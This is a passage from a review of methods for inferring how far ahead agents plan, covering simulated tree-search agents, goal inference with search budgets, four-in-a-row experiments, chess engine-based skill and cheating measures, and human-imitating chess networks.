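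Even the successful recovery in mazes may not carry over to other tasks. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that click to reveal rewards in a branching tree, with a penalty for each click, and then choose a path. The agents planned one, two or three steps ahead, and the fitted model was the same one that generated their behavior. In a two-level tree, the fit found the right number of steps 33% of the time, which is chance, because all three kinds of agent behaved alike. In a six-level tree, it was right 72% of the time. The fits used a record of every click, which is much more information than an observer of chess moves has.

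Agents also fall short for reasons other than a limited budget. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with bounded memory, which earlier work on limited computation had largely left out. An agent that forgets half of what it found may look like one that searched half as much. Dubey and colleagues usually recovered both the planning horizon and the memory limit of their simulated agents in the deeper trees, but again they knew the exact form of both limits.

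Kim and colleagues' model of road crossing and driving is a close successor to the budget model, but its weights on the different depths change from moment to moment. For pedestrians, the full model predicted 64.7% of actions, compared with 61.7% for a mixture that stayed fixed during each crossing and 61.0% for a single depth shared by everyone. The largest gain among these models came from letting the mixture respond to the situation, although this also gives the model more freedom to fit behavior unrelated to foresight.

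Kim and colleagues also looked for correlations with traits measured outside the task. Inferred depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians, with a correlation of −0.295. This weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. On the highway, the change in depth near another car correlated with impulsivity at 0.423 after the same adjustment. But separate training runs agreed only weakly on how much each driver's depth changed, with reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.28, which makes the estimate a poor measure of an individual.

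### Budgets in goal inference

People allow for mistakes when they teach, help, or decide whether to forgive someone. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that most formal models of this ability have assumed nearly optimal agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had relaxed that assumption in 2020 by giving their agents a random search budget. They wanted to infer goals and used the budget to explain failures.

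After examining each state, the agent continues with probability q, and it stops searching the r-th time it fails to continue. Most experiments used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. The search is also partly random, since the agent usually explores the states that look most promising but sometimes tries others. The agent draws a new budget only when its partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens, so one small budget can explain a series of bad moves. Jacob and colleagues instead draw a new budget for every move.

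An observer can't add up the probabilities of every possible plan, so the method keeps a limited set of guesses, ten for each goal in the main experiments. Each guess combines a goal with a partial plan. After each move the agent makes, the method shifts weight toward the guesses that predicted it. It extends a plan only when the agent has moved past the plan's end, which saves a lot of computation.

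Placing the randomness in the planning changes what the model infers about an agent's goal when the agent turns back. In one route, an agent picks up a key, walks on, and then returns for a second key that it needs to reach a blue gem. People who watched this switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, and so did the budget model. A Boltzmann model kept giving a high probability to a yellow gem, because it treats undoing a step as an ordinary slip. Over ten such routes, the budget model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

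The budget model's clearest advantage over the ordinary Boltzmann model is speed. In a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals, it took 28 seconds per observed step, while the Boltzmann model took 1,069. The comparison of accuracy is less one-sided. After three-quarters of the route, the budget model ranked the right goal first 87% of the time in the cyberattack and 74% of the time in a puzzle with doors, keys and three possible gems. The ordinary Boltzmann model scored 5% and 33%, no better than chance, but mainly because it hadn't finished calculating the values of so many states. A version that was given the agents' routes in advance, and so could concentrate on the relevant states, scored 100% and 80%.

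Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r and q by hand rather than learning them from behavior, but they did test the effect of wrong settings. When the agents in the gem puzzle had an average budget of 8 states instead of the assumed 38, accuracy at inferring their goals fell from 73% to 53%, partly because such agents behave more randomly. Accuracy was 79% on routes from five people, whose way of planning was unknown. An observer can thus often infer the right goal with the wrong budget, so success at inferring goals is not good evidence that the budget is right.

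### Fits to AI systems

The method applies to machines as well as people, but little published work fits an unknown search budget to an AI system's moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits search models to language models' moves in the board game four-in-a-row, but it takes the search trees from the models' written reasoning. The closest work in which the depth is hidden comes from game theory, where the unknown is a player's level of reasoning about its opponents. *CHBench* (2025), for example, describes each language model as a mixture of four such levels.

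Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted a similar mixture to four language models. Each model played 144 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes. The probability of choosing a given option is

½w_0 + Σ_k w_k / (1 + exp(−λΔ_k)), with k running from 1 to 3.

Here w_k is the weight on level k, Δ_k is the option's advantage against an opponent one level lower, and λ sets how reliably the player follows that advantage. This has the same form as the sum over budgets, with levels in place of running times. The estimated depth is the average level.

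GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an estimated depth of 2.07. The estimates for the other three models, and for people who had played the same games, were near 1. GPT-OSS was the only model that wrote out its reasoning. It could use up to 4,096 tokens, while the others were limited to 12. The higher estimate is consistent with this visible difference in effort, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that writing out the reasoning caused the greater depth.

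Ferraz and colleagues warn that the fit describes GPT-OSS's choices and doesn't show that it reasons more deeply internally. For example, the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, which they also tested, made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, yet an internal signal of the payoffs was more strongly linked to the instruction-trained version's choices. Fitting a model only to their choices would barely distinguish the two versions.

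The estimated level may not reflect computation at the time of the choice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that language models select a level mainly from the category of game, without working it out for the specific game. If so, the fit would measure a stored response to a familiar kind of problem. Zhang and Sarkar say that earlier fits of this kind also share the weakness of the negotiation game, because nobody checked that each level would lead to a different choice.

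Chess engines would allow a stricter test than people or language models, because an experimenter can set how many positions an engine searches before each move, hide the number, and check whether the fit recovers it. The fit should use a different evaluation function from the engine's, unlike in the maze experiment, because an observer of an unfamiliar system wouldn't have the right one.

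## Laboratory tests of estimated planning depth in people

Psychologists can test an estimate of a person's planning depth by limiting the person's time, giving them practice and recording where they look, then checking whether the estimate changes as it should. They rely on these indirect tests because nobody can set how many positions a person searches before choosing a move. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough tests of this kind.

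The participants played a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search completely, but the patterns that matter are simple enough to list. Chen and colleagues later had language models play the same game.

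### A search model for each player

The model's evaluation function looks at five features: how close the pieces are to the center, two adjacent pieces with room to make four, two separated pieces with room to make four, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. Each feature has a weight. From Black's point of view, a position is worth

V = w_center · (centrality of Black's pieces − centrality of White's) + c_B · Σ w_i n_i(Black) − c_W · Σ w_i n_i(White) + noise.

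Here n_i counts how often pattern i appears for each side. The multiplier c is a fitted constant C for the side to move and 1 for the other side. They differ because the side to move can turn three in a row into an immediate win, while the other side's three in a row may be blocked first. The noise is a new random number for each position.

To choose a move, the model works as follows.

1. With probability λ, it plays a random move and skips the other steps.
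2. Otherwise, it drops each pattern at each place on the board from the evaluation function with probability δ. A dropped pattern stays invisible throughout the search, which represents a lapse of attention.
3. It follows the best line found so far, in which both sides make their highest-rated moves, and scores every legal move from the position at the end.
4. It prunes the moves that score worse than the best one by more than a threshold θ.
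5. It passes the scores back up the tree by minimax.
6. It stops with probability γ, or if it has worked out the result of the game for certain. Otherwise it returns to step 3.
7. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest score.

This is called best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves that score 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first and scores White's three replies at 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply worst for Black, so the first move is now worth only 0.3, and the search switches to the second. The model therefore searches some lines much more deeply than others. It can also make gross errors. If it has dropped the pattern for a completed four, it may prune a move that wins immediately, and people miss such moves too.

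The model has ten parameters for each person: the five weights plus C, θ, γ, δ and λ. Because the weights are fitted separately for each person, a player who judges positions better can get better weights instead of a deeper search. The latent inference budget model of chess did not allow this.

Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the best line when the search stops, counting both players' moves. Depth isn't one of the model's ten parameters, so they estimated it by running each person's fitted model ten times on each of 5,482 positions from games between people and averaging the depths. The positions were the same for everyone, so the estimate doesn't depend on which games a person played. It depends mainly on the stopping probability γ, with a rank correlation of −0.87, and only slightly on the pruning threshold, so it is largely γ expressed as a number of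 moves.

### Checks against moves, thinking times and eye movements

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. The model predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time on an empty board and 6% on a half-full one. Another 40 people had to choose between two moves in deliberately difficult positions. The model predicted 58.6% of their choices from their play in earlier games, compared with 50% for guessing.

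The model's predictions became considerably worse when it didn't search, when it didn't drop patterns, or when any of the features was removed. But versions that searched every line to the same depth, or always ran the same number of rounds, did almost as well as the main model. Given these features, the moves are good evidence that people search but weak evidence about how they do it.

*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* observed some of the search directly by letting people try out moves on a spare board before committing to one. People tried only a limited number of moves and concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had opened up, so they overlooked the opponent's winning moves. The minimax search in the four-in-a-row model does take the opponent's moves into account.

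Thinking times can be used to check the model against data it wasn't fitted to. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to people's moves alone, then used the size of its search tree to predict how long each move took. To make these predictions, they added a rule that stops the search once further work is unlikely to change the decision. The predicted and actual times correlated at 0.351 on average. This correlation is modest, but there would be no reason to expect it if the model matched people's moves only by chance.

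The researchers also tracked the eyes of ten players. The squares the model visited during its search correlated at 0.535 with the squares the players looked at. People may look at an important square without planning a move there, so splitting the model's best line by depth is more informative. Squares up to seven plies ahead helped predict where people looked, although the nearest moves mattered most. This suggests that people at least occasionally consider moves that far ahead.

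Researchers usually test a fitting method by parameter recovery, simulating players with known parameters and checking whether the fit finds them. Jacob and colleagues did this with their maze agents, but here it would have taken too much computing time, because fitting one model to one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores. An earlier version of the paper, *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), describes checks that needed less computing time. When the same games were fitted twice, the two sets of depth estimates correlated at 0.86 across people. Estimates from different practice sessions correlated at only 0.508, because both errors in the fit and real changes in how people played lowered the correlation.

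They also tested whether one kind of improvement could appear in the model's estimates as another. They removed search, pattern dropping or individual weights from the model in turn and checked whether the other estimates shifted to compensate. Some of the ten parameters traded off against each other, but the researchers found no trade-off involving depth that could explain their main results. These checks show that the estimates are repeatable, but not that they are accurate, because a biased method can repeat the same error.

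### Practice and time pressure

Three further datasets test whether the depth estimate changes with experience and thinking time. In a learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, with the limit chosen at random for each game. The third dataset covers 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. The table shows each fitted trend multiplied by the range it covers. Evaluation quality is the correlation between a player's evaluation function and the true result of a position under perfect play.

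| Change in conditions | Elo rating | Planning depth, in plies | Patterns overlooked, in percentage points | Evaluation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From session 1 to session 5 | +86 | +1.0 | −4.8 | −0.03 |
| From 20 to 100 games on the app | +90 | +0.9 | −2.1 | +0.05 |
| From 5 to 20 seconds per move | −30 (not significant) | +0.6 | +4.1 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Players in the learning experiment gained 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a loss of about 7 from slightly worse evaluation. That leaves about 15 points unexplained. The estimates for planning and oversights have standard errors of 11 and 12, so they don't establish that fewer oversights mattered more than deeper planning.

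The app users improved in both planning depth and evaluation. They had started with a worse evaluation function than the laboratory players, so they had more to learn. This is reassuring because it means the method doesn't automatically attribute every improvement to search.

People in the learning experiment also played slightly faster in later sessions, even as their estimated depth rose. The researchers suggest that practice helps people recognize important patterns and so evaluate more positions per second. In a memory test, experienced players were better than beginners at reconstructing the patterns the model uses. In one position, 84.2% of experienced players correctly placed a three-in-a-row, compared with 42.1% of beginners.

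But we would also expect stored planning to produce faster play with better moves. Suppose a player learns to recognize an arrangement of pieces that leads to a win several moves later. If the arrangement isn't among the model's five features, the estimated depth may increase even if the player isn't searching deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out additional features, but point out that the link between depth and playing strength held in all 22 versions of the model where they could test it. However, most of those versions changed the search, the noise or the weights on existing patterns, and only one added a new kind of pattern. The result is therefore less secure if the model is wrong about which patterns people recognize than if it is wrong about how they search.

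The time-pressure experiment is a stronger test in this respect, because the researchers assigned the time limits and a player's knowledge is unlikely to change from one game to the next. Estimated depth rose with the time available, as it should if it measures computation, but playing strength did not. Under the model, the explanation is that people overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which canceled the benefit of searching deeper.

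It isn't obvious why extra time would make people less attentive. The fit may instead have matched similar play by overestimating both search and oversights at the longest limit. The checks for trade-offs found no sign of this, but parameter recovery would have tested it more directly.

Playing strength may also be too coarse a measure of what extra search achieves. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared about 25,000 moves by Lichess players in two common positions. In one position, Stockfish's top move was the same after searching one ply and after searching 15. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time thought longer in both positions, but their moves improved only in the second, and the weaker players' moves improved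 most. A rating averages over both kinds of position, so it may hide a benefit that appears only where deeper search finds a better move.

### Why the depth of four to six is not a literal count

The four-in-a-row model fits individual players best with depths of 4 to 6 plies. This is more than players say they look ahead, and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution against taking the number literally, partly because noise accumulates along each line the model considers. In effect, the model's plan is definite for the first few moves and only rough for later ones.

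The other reason is that the model stops at random, whereas people tend to stop when more thought seems pointless. Suppose the model has settled on a move after 20 rounds of search, when its best line is three plies long. Another 80 rounds extend the line to six plies but don't change the move. A person who stopped after 20 rounds would have played the same move, so the choice doesn't reveal whether the depth was three or six.

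The rule that the researchers added to predict thinking times avoids some of this wasted search by stopping the model once its preferred move has stayed the same for a set number of rounds, 50 in their analysis. The rule lowers the estimated depth by an amount that depends on the number of rounds. An observer can't infer that number from choices alone, because search that leaves the preferred move unchanged doesn't affect the choice. Thinking times could help, since a player who keeps searching after settling on a move takes longer, but the observer would also need to know how long the player spends on each position.

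The effect of expertise is less sensitive to this problem, since van Opheusden and colleagues found that planning depth increased with expertise over a range of stopping thresholds. Similarly, the two versions of their paper report different depths but the same effect of time per move. In the 2021 version, estimated depth was about 3.8 plies at 5 seconds per move and 4.4 at 20 seconds. In the published version, the estimates for the same experiment are about one ply higher throughout, but depth still increases by 0.042 plies for each extra second.

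Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than estimates of absolute depth. If the model overestimates everyone's depth by two plies, the difference between the first session and the last is still correct. The comparison is wrong only if the error changes between sessions, for example because practice teaches people to stop searching once they have settled on a move.

Comparing different groups of people is riskier than comparing the same people under different conditions, because the groups may differ in ways the model leaves out. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* fitted the four-in-a-row model to people aged 8 to 25. Depth, evaluation quality and attention all contributed to playing strength, but they changed differently with age. If children notice different patterns from adults, that could explain part of a difference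 in estimated depth.

### Shallow search in new games

People seem to search much less in games they have never played before. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variants with different boards and rules. No one played the same game more than once.

The researchers compared three models of the 9,892 moves. The first chose moves at random, and the second, adapted from the four-in-a-row model, searched about five plies deep. The third looked only one ply ahead and scored each move by how much it advanced the player's lines and blocked the opponent's. This shallow model fitted best. On average, it gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deep model gave them, and it was the largest component of a mixture of the three in 37 of the 41 games.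 Late in a game, deeper versions did about as well, perhaps because fewer legal moves remained and people could look further ahead.

Taken literally, the two studies would mean that people look one ply ahead in their first game but about 5.5 plies ahead, on average, in their first session of four-in-a-row. Some of this difference may be real, but the two models also rely differently on search and evaluation. The shallow model gives credit for blocking the opponent, which replaces some of the search that a deeper planner would do, so the two depths aren't directly comparable. The deep model also used a more sophisticated evaluation function, so depth alone doesn't explain its worse fit in the main comparison.

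### Adapting to difficulty and randomness

A person's planning depth may vary. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) studied this with puzzles on a phone. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. The analysis covers 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

Here depth means the number of gems a player plans to collect, not the number of moves. The researchers built eight planners. A planner of depth n finds the shortest path that collects n gems, follows it, and plans again. A planner of depth one heads for the nearest gem, which sometimes leads to a dead end. A puzzle's required depth is the smallest n at which the planner can solve it.

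For each puzzle, the researchers counted how many gems people collected before they first turned back, and compared this with 500 runs of each planner. They grouped the puzzles by required depth, from one to eight. In every group, the planner with exactly the required depth was most often the best match for people. People might judge at a glance how much planning a puzzle needs, or they might plan one gem ahead, then two, and so on until they find a plan that works.

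The comparison may exaggerate how closely people adapt their planning depth to each puzzle. Anyone who solves a puzzle at the first attempt collects all the gems, and so resembles any planner that usually solves it, however far ahead the person looked. Eluchans and colleagues also tried planners that sometimes move at random, and these fitted the data better. Among them, a planner that adapted its depth fitted better than fixed depths of one to seven, but no better than a fixed depth of eight. The study therefore gives good evidence against a small fixed depth, but much weaker evidence that people plan only as far as they need to.

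*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also put less effort into planning when the future is unpredictable. In the experiments, 300 people moved down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step and collecting points. Each person faced one of three kinds of randomness: some chests contained a different number of points from the one on the label, the numbers on later chests changed along the way, or the game sometimes reversed the player's choice. All three made people spend less time on their first choice. The fitted trends imply that this time fell by more than a third from the most to the least predictable conditions.

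Lei and colleagues fitted models in which randomness changed either how much of the tree people considered, such as how many rows ahead they looked, or how reliably they chose the option they valued more. In the best models, randomness left the depth limit unchanged but made choices less sensitive to value, which is equivalent to a higher noise level τ. If Lei and colleagues had allowed only the depth to vary, they would probably have reported that randomness makes people look less far ahead. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people in a three-step task saved effort by ignoring unlikely outcomes as well as by reducing their depth.

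## Strength and depth estimated from chess moves

Chess provides far more data than laboratory experiments can. Records of serious games go back to the nineteenth century, and computer programs now judge moves better than any person. A researcher can use a strong engine to score the legal moves in a position and measure how far the played move falls short of the best one. With enough positions, the researcher can estimate playing strength from these shortfalls without using the results of the games. The shortfalls may also contain information about how far ahead the player looked, but depth has proved much harder to estimate than strength.

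### Average loss per move

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world champions in this way. They ran the engine Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. For each position, they subtracted the score of the champion's move from that of Crafty's preferred move, measured in pawns, then averaged the differences. Vladimir Kramnik had the lowest average loss in a single match, 0.0903 pawns per move in 2000. José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average over all the matches.

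The average loss depends on the positions as well as the player, because calm positions, which Capablanca liked, offer fewer chances to go wrong. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done with equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. They also cite Garry Kasparov, another champion, who speculated that Capablanca sometimes didn't bother to calculate deep variations because he could find moves that needed no calculation. If Kasparov is right, Capablanca may have searched less than some of the other champions even though he had the lowest average loss.

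Readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the champions whose moves it was used to evaluate. Guid and Bratko therefore varied Crafty's search depth from 2 to 12 plies in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* and repeated the comparison with three stronger engines. Capablanca ranked above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, at every depth and with every engine. This consistency is reassuring if the score is meant to measure strength, but it makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of search, because an engine looking about two plies ahead can't check a champion's deep calculations and still produced the same ranking.

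The size of the losses is less stable than the ranking. In one position from a 1914 game, ten versions of various engines, all searching 12 plies, gave scores from +0.20 to −0.35. An average loss of 0.12 pawns therefore means little unless the reader knows the engine and its search depth.

### Turning losses into a rating

Average loss also doesn't account for the alternatives a player had. One clearly best move is easier to find than the best of five nearly equal ones. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used the scores of all the reasonable moves to predict how often players of a given strength choose each one.

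Their yardstick was the engine Rybka 3, searching to depth 13. For each move i they calculated a deficit d_i, the amount by which it falls short of the best move, scaled so that differences count for less when one side is far ahead. A deficit of 0.40 is about half a pawn in a level position and about a whole pawn for a player who is two pawns up. The model turns the deficits into probabilities in two steps:

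y_i = exp(−(d_i / s)^c)

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i)

Here p_0 is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity, and a smaller s means the player notices smaller differences between moves. The parameter c is consistency, and a larger c means fewer big mistakes.

Suppose a position has three moves with deficits of 0, 0.10 and 0.40, and a player has s = 0.10 and c = 0.5. Then y is 1 for the best move, e^−1 = 0.368 for the second and e^−2 = 0.135 for the third. The probabilities must satisfy

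p_0 + p_0^2.718 + p_0^7.389 = 1,

which gives p_0 = 0.65. The player chooses the best move about 65% of the time, the second about 31% and the third about 4%.

Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to games between players of nearly equal rating. The table gives some of their results for 2006–2009, with the three-move example worked out for each rating.

| Rating | s | c | Engine's first choice played, predicted / actual (%) | Average scaled loss, predicted / actual | Three-move example (%) |
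|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2 / 56.3 | 0.056 / 0.056 | 68, 30, 2 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3 / 51.8 | 0.072 / 0.074 | 65, 31, 4 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9 / 46.1 | 0.110 / 0.115 | 61, 31, 8 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0 / 42.9 | 0.133 / 0.137 | 59, 31, 10 |

In the example, players of all four ratings choose the slightly inferior move about equally often. The weaker players do worse mainly because they choose the bad move more often. Sensitivity improves fairly smoothly with rating, although players rated 1800 did slightly better than those rated 1900. Players with the same rating also had nearly the same s in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, so Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings had not inflated.

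### Use in cheating inquiries

Regan recalls in *Chess and Informatics* (2017) that cheating accusations at the 2006 world championship match drew him into this field. Haworth, Biswas and Regan argue in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that chess has to guard against unjustified accusations as well as cheating, and report a recent rise in both.

A player who secretly consults an engine should match the engine's choices more often than the player's rating predicts. In a made-up case, the model predicts that a player will choose the engine's first move in 52% of 300 positions, or 156 times. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is at most about 8.7. A player who matches 190 times has a z-score of about 3.9, which means the count is about 3.9 standard deviations above the prediction. An honest player has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of scoring that high.

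More than 20,000 players have master-level ratings, so testing them all would produce about one score that improbable even if nobody cheated. The model also assumes that successive moves are independent, although Regan and Haworth acknowledge that real moves often belong to an overall plan. If moves that match the engine's choice tend to come in runs, high scores will occur by luck more often than calculated. And a high z-score is only evidence that the moves are better than the rating predicts. An improving junior whose rating lags could produce one, and so could a player who prepared the positions at home with an engine, which is legal and a form of stored planning.

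### The failed depth parameter

Neither s nor c represents search. A player with a low s may calculate a long way ahead or may recognize good moves at a glance. But the data contained a hint that depth matters. When the engine gave two moves exactly the same final score, the model predicted that people would choose them equally often. Biswas and Regan report in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* that people instead chose the first one on the engine's list 58% of the time. That move had usually looked better at shallow depths, so players seemed to be responding to what a shallow search would find.

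Engines search one ply deep, then two, then three, and rescore the moves each time. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, describes how he tried to use these intermediate scores to give each player a habitual depth. In place of y_i, the new model used

u_i = Σ_j w_j · exp(−(d_ij / s)^c),

where d_ij is the deficit of move i when the engine has searched to depth j, and w_j is the weight the player puts on that depth. The average of the depths, weighted by w_j, would be the player's habitual depth.

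A fitting program starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the fit. It almost always had one best answer when s and c were the only parameters, but once depth was added, it kept getting stuck at settings that were better than their neighbors but not the best overall. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), a set of Regan's course notes, describes the result as a "moonscape of bad local minima". From many starting points, the depth drifted toward zero and s and c took wild values, however strong the players were.

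Regan suspects that the engine's noisy scores at the lowest depths sometimes matched the players' moves by chance. The parameters may also have partly substituted for one another, since a change in s or c can offset part of a change in depth. This would be a milder version of the exact trade-off between search and evaluation.

A later attempt replaced each player's depth with a weight, h, on the shallow scores. According to the University at Buffalo notes, h fitted large sets of games very well in 2016 but was too unstable to use for individual players. Regan kept using the model with only s and c through 2019. The version that replaced it includes shallow scores and correctly predicts that players will fall for some small traps, but it sets the influence of those scores globally instead of estimating it for each player. After about a decade of work, the model can rate a player's strength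 from recorded moves, but it has no parameter for how deeply that player thinks.

### The depth of satisficing

Tamal Biswas, Regan's doctoral student, found a way to estimate depth from players' mistakes. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean stopping at an option that seems good enough. A chess player who makes a mistake has often stopped too early, while the move still looked good. His measure, the depth of satisficing, is the last engine depth at which the mistaken move still looks best.

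Regan illustrates this with a game from the 2008 world championship match, in which Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight and lost to Viswanathan Anand. Anand's queen could take the knight, but Kramnik could then move a rook to attack the queen and another piece behind it. Kramnik seems to have followed the line until he was a pawn ahead. The engine Stockfish 6 also scored the capture as good for him at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found a knight move that leaves Anand with an unstoppable pawn. The depth of satisficing for Kramnik's move is therefore 14.

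Depth of satisficing is best read as a scale of difficulty, which ranks mistakes by how much work a given engine needs to expose them. It does not measure how many plies Kramnik saw. If his capture is the first ply of the line, the position that apparently satisfied him comes after the eleventh and Anand's winning knight move is the twelfth, but Stockfish reached its verdict only at a nominal depth of 15. Engines follow some lines further than others, so an engine's depth is a setting of the particular program. Biswas and Regan estimate that Stockfish at depth 19 plays at a level of about 2650, while Regan and Haworth put Rybka 3 at 2650 to 2700 at depth 13.

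Many mistakes don't look best at any depth, so Biswas and Regan also define the measure for groups of players. They take the positions where the played move looked worse as the search deepened. At each depth, they average the deficits of the played moves and, separately, those of the moves that turned out to be best. At shallow depths, the played moves look better on average. The group's depth of satisficing is the depth at which the two averages cross.

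*Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016) applied this to more than 1.08 million moves from over 17,500 games played between 2010 and 2014. The crossover depth rose steadily with rating from 1300 to 2800, with both the Stockfish and Komodo engines. It was close to zero for the weakest players and barely above 10 for the best. The paper points out that only the moves where players went wrong are needed to tell them apart.

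The rise in depth of satisficing with playing strength is good evidence that stronger players make subtler mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they search further. A player who learns to recognize common traps on sight avoids the mistakes that an engine exposes at shallow depths. The engine has to search deeper to expose the mistakes that remain, so the depth of satisficing goes up even though the player searches no more than before. The near-zero estimates for the weakest players can't be literal search depths either, since even a novice usually looks at what the opponent could capture next.

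Time pressure gives somewhat better evidence that the measure responds to computation. Players usually have to complete 40 moves within a fixed time and often use most of it early. Regan found a lower depth of satisficing on moves 26–40 than on moves 9–25. The same people played both sets of moves, so their knowledge didn't change, but later positions differ in ways that could also affect the measure.

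### How much depends on the position

Regan now thinks his original model was wrong to treat depth as mainly a property of the player. People search until they are satisfied, rather than to a depth they picked beforehand, and features of the position influence how far they go.

Biswas and Regan measured one such feature, which they call swing. A move swings up if it looks poor at shallow depths but turns out to be good, as a sound sacrifice does. Players rated 2700 found the best move 72% of the time when it had little swing and 29% of the time when it had the most. For players rated 2200, the figures were 62% and 21%. Swing therefore made much more difference than 500 rating points did. An observer who saw the stronger players only in difficult positions and the weaker ones only in easy positions would rank them in the wrong order.

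The time available also matters a great deal. Biswas and Regan analyzed the 2013 world blitz chess championship, where each player had three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. The players' average rating was 2611, but by these measures their moves usually resembled those of players rated 1800 to 2100 in slow games. This is what we would expect if much of their normal strength comes from thinking during the game.

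But when people choose how long to think, they can play worse on the moves they think about longer. In a class demonstration described in the University at Buffalo notes, Regan analyzed games by players rated under 2000. They performed at a level below 1100 on moves that took at least 300 seconds and above 2800 on moves that took 8 seconds or less. Presumably the long thoughts came in hard positions and many of the quick moves were obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Anyone who assumed that better moves took more thought would have wrongly concluded that the players thought more about the quick moves.

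### Human strength without search

Imitation networks raise a more basic problem for inferring search from strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess model designed to play the move a person would play, including mistakes. According to *Maia-2* (2024), Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on games by players at a different level from 1100 to 1900. The networks predict a move directly from the position, without any search.

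*Chessformer* compares several such systems on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess. Without search, the original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, and Maia-3, the newest version, predicted 57.1%. Another system, Allie, predicted 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. In the latent inference budget model of chess, search had improved a weaker network's accuracy by about two percentage points. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a good enough network may already provide most of what search adds when predicting human moves.

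Maia-2 is the clearest counterexample, because one network plays at every level. It takes the players' ratings as an input, and changing them changes its moves but not its weights or the amount of computation. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. In these positions it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at settings from 1800 to 1999. An observer who estimated search depth from these results would wrongly report a large difference between the low and high settings.

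Maia-2's low rating setting doesn't seem to remove much of the network's knowledge of the position either. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer, which turns this activity into moves, raised the score at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. They trained that layer to give the best move, so the experiment shows that the information was available but doesn't show how Maia-2 normally produces its weaker moves.

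A network that imitates people can learn how their moves change under time pressure and reproduce that change without having less time itself. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that receives the players' clock times along with the position. It predicted people's moves better than Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were nearly out of time. Part of that lead comes from training, since Maia-3 never saw moves made in time trouble, but shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. A drop in quality under a shorter time limit is therefore weaker evidence of search if the system has learned from people who were short of time.

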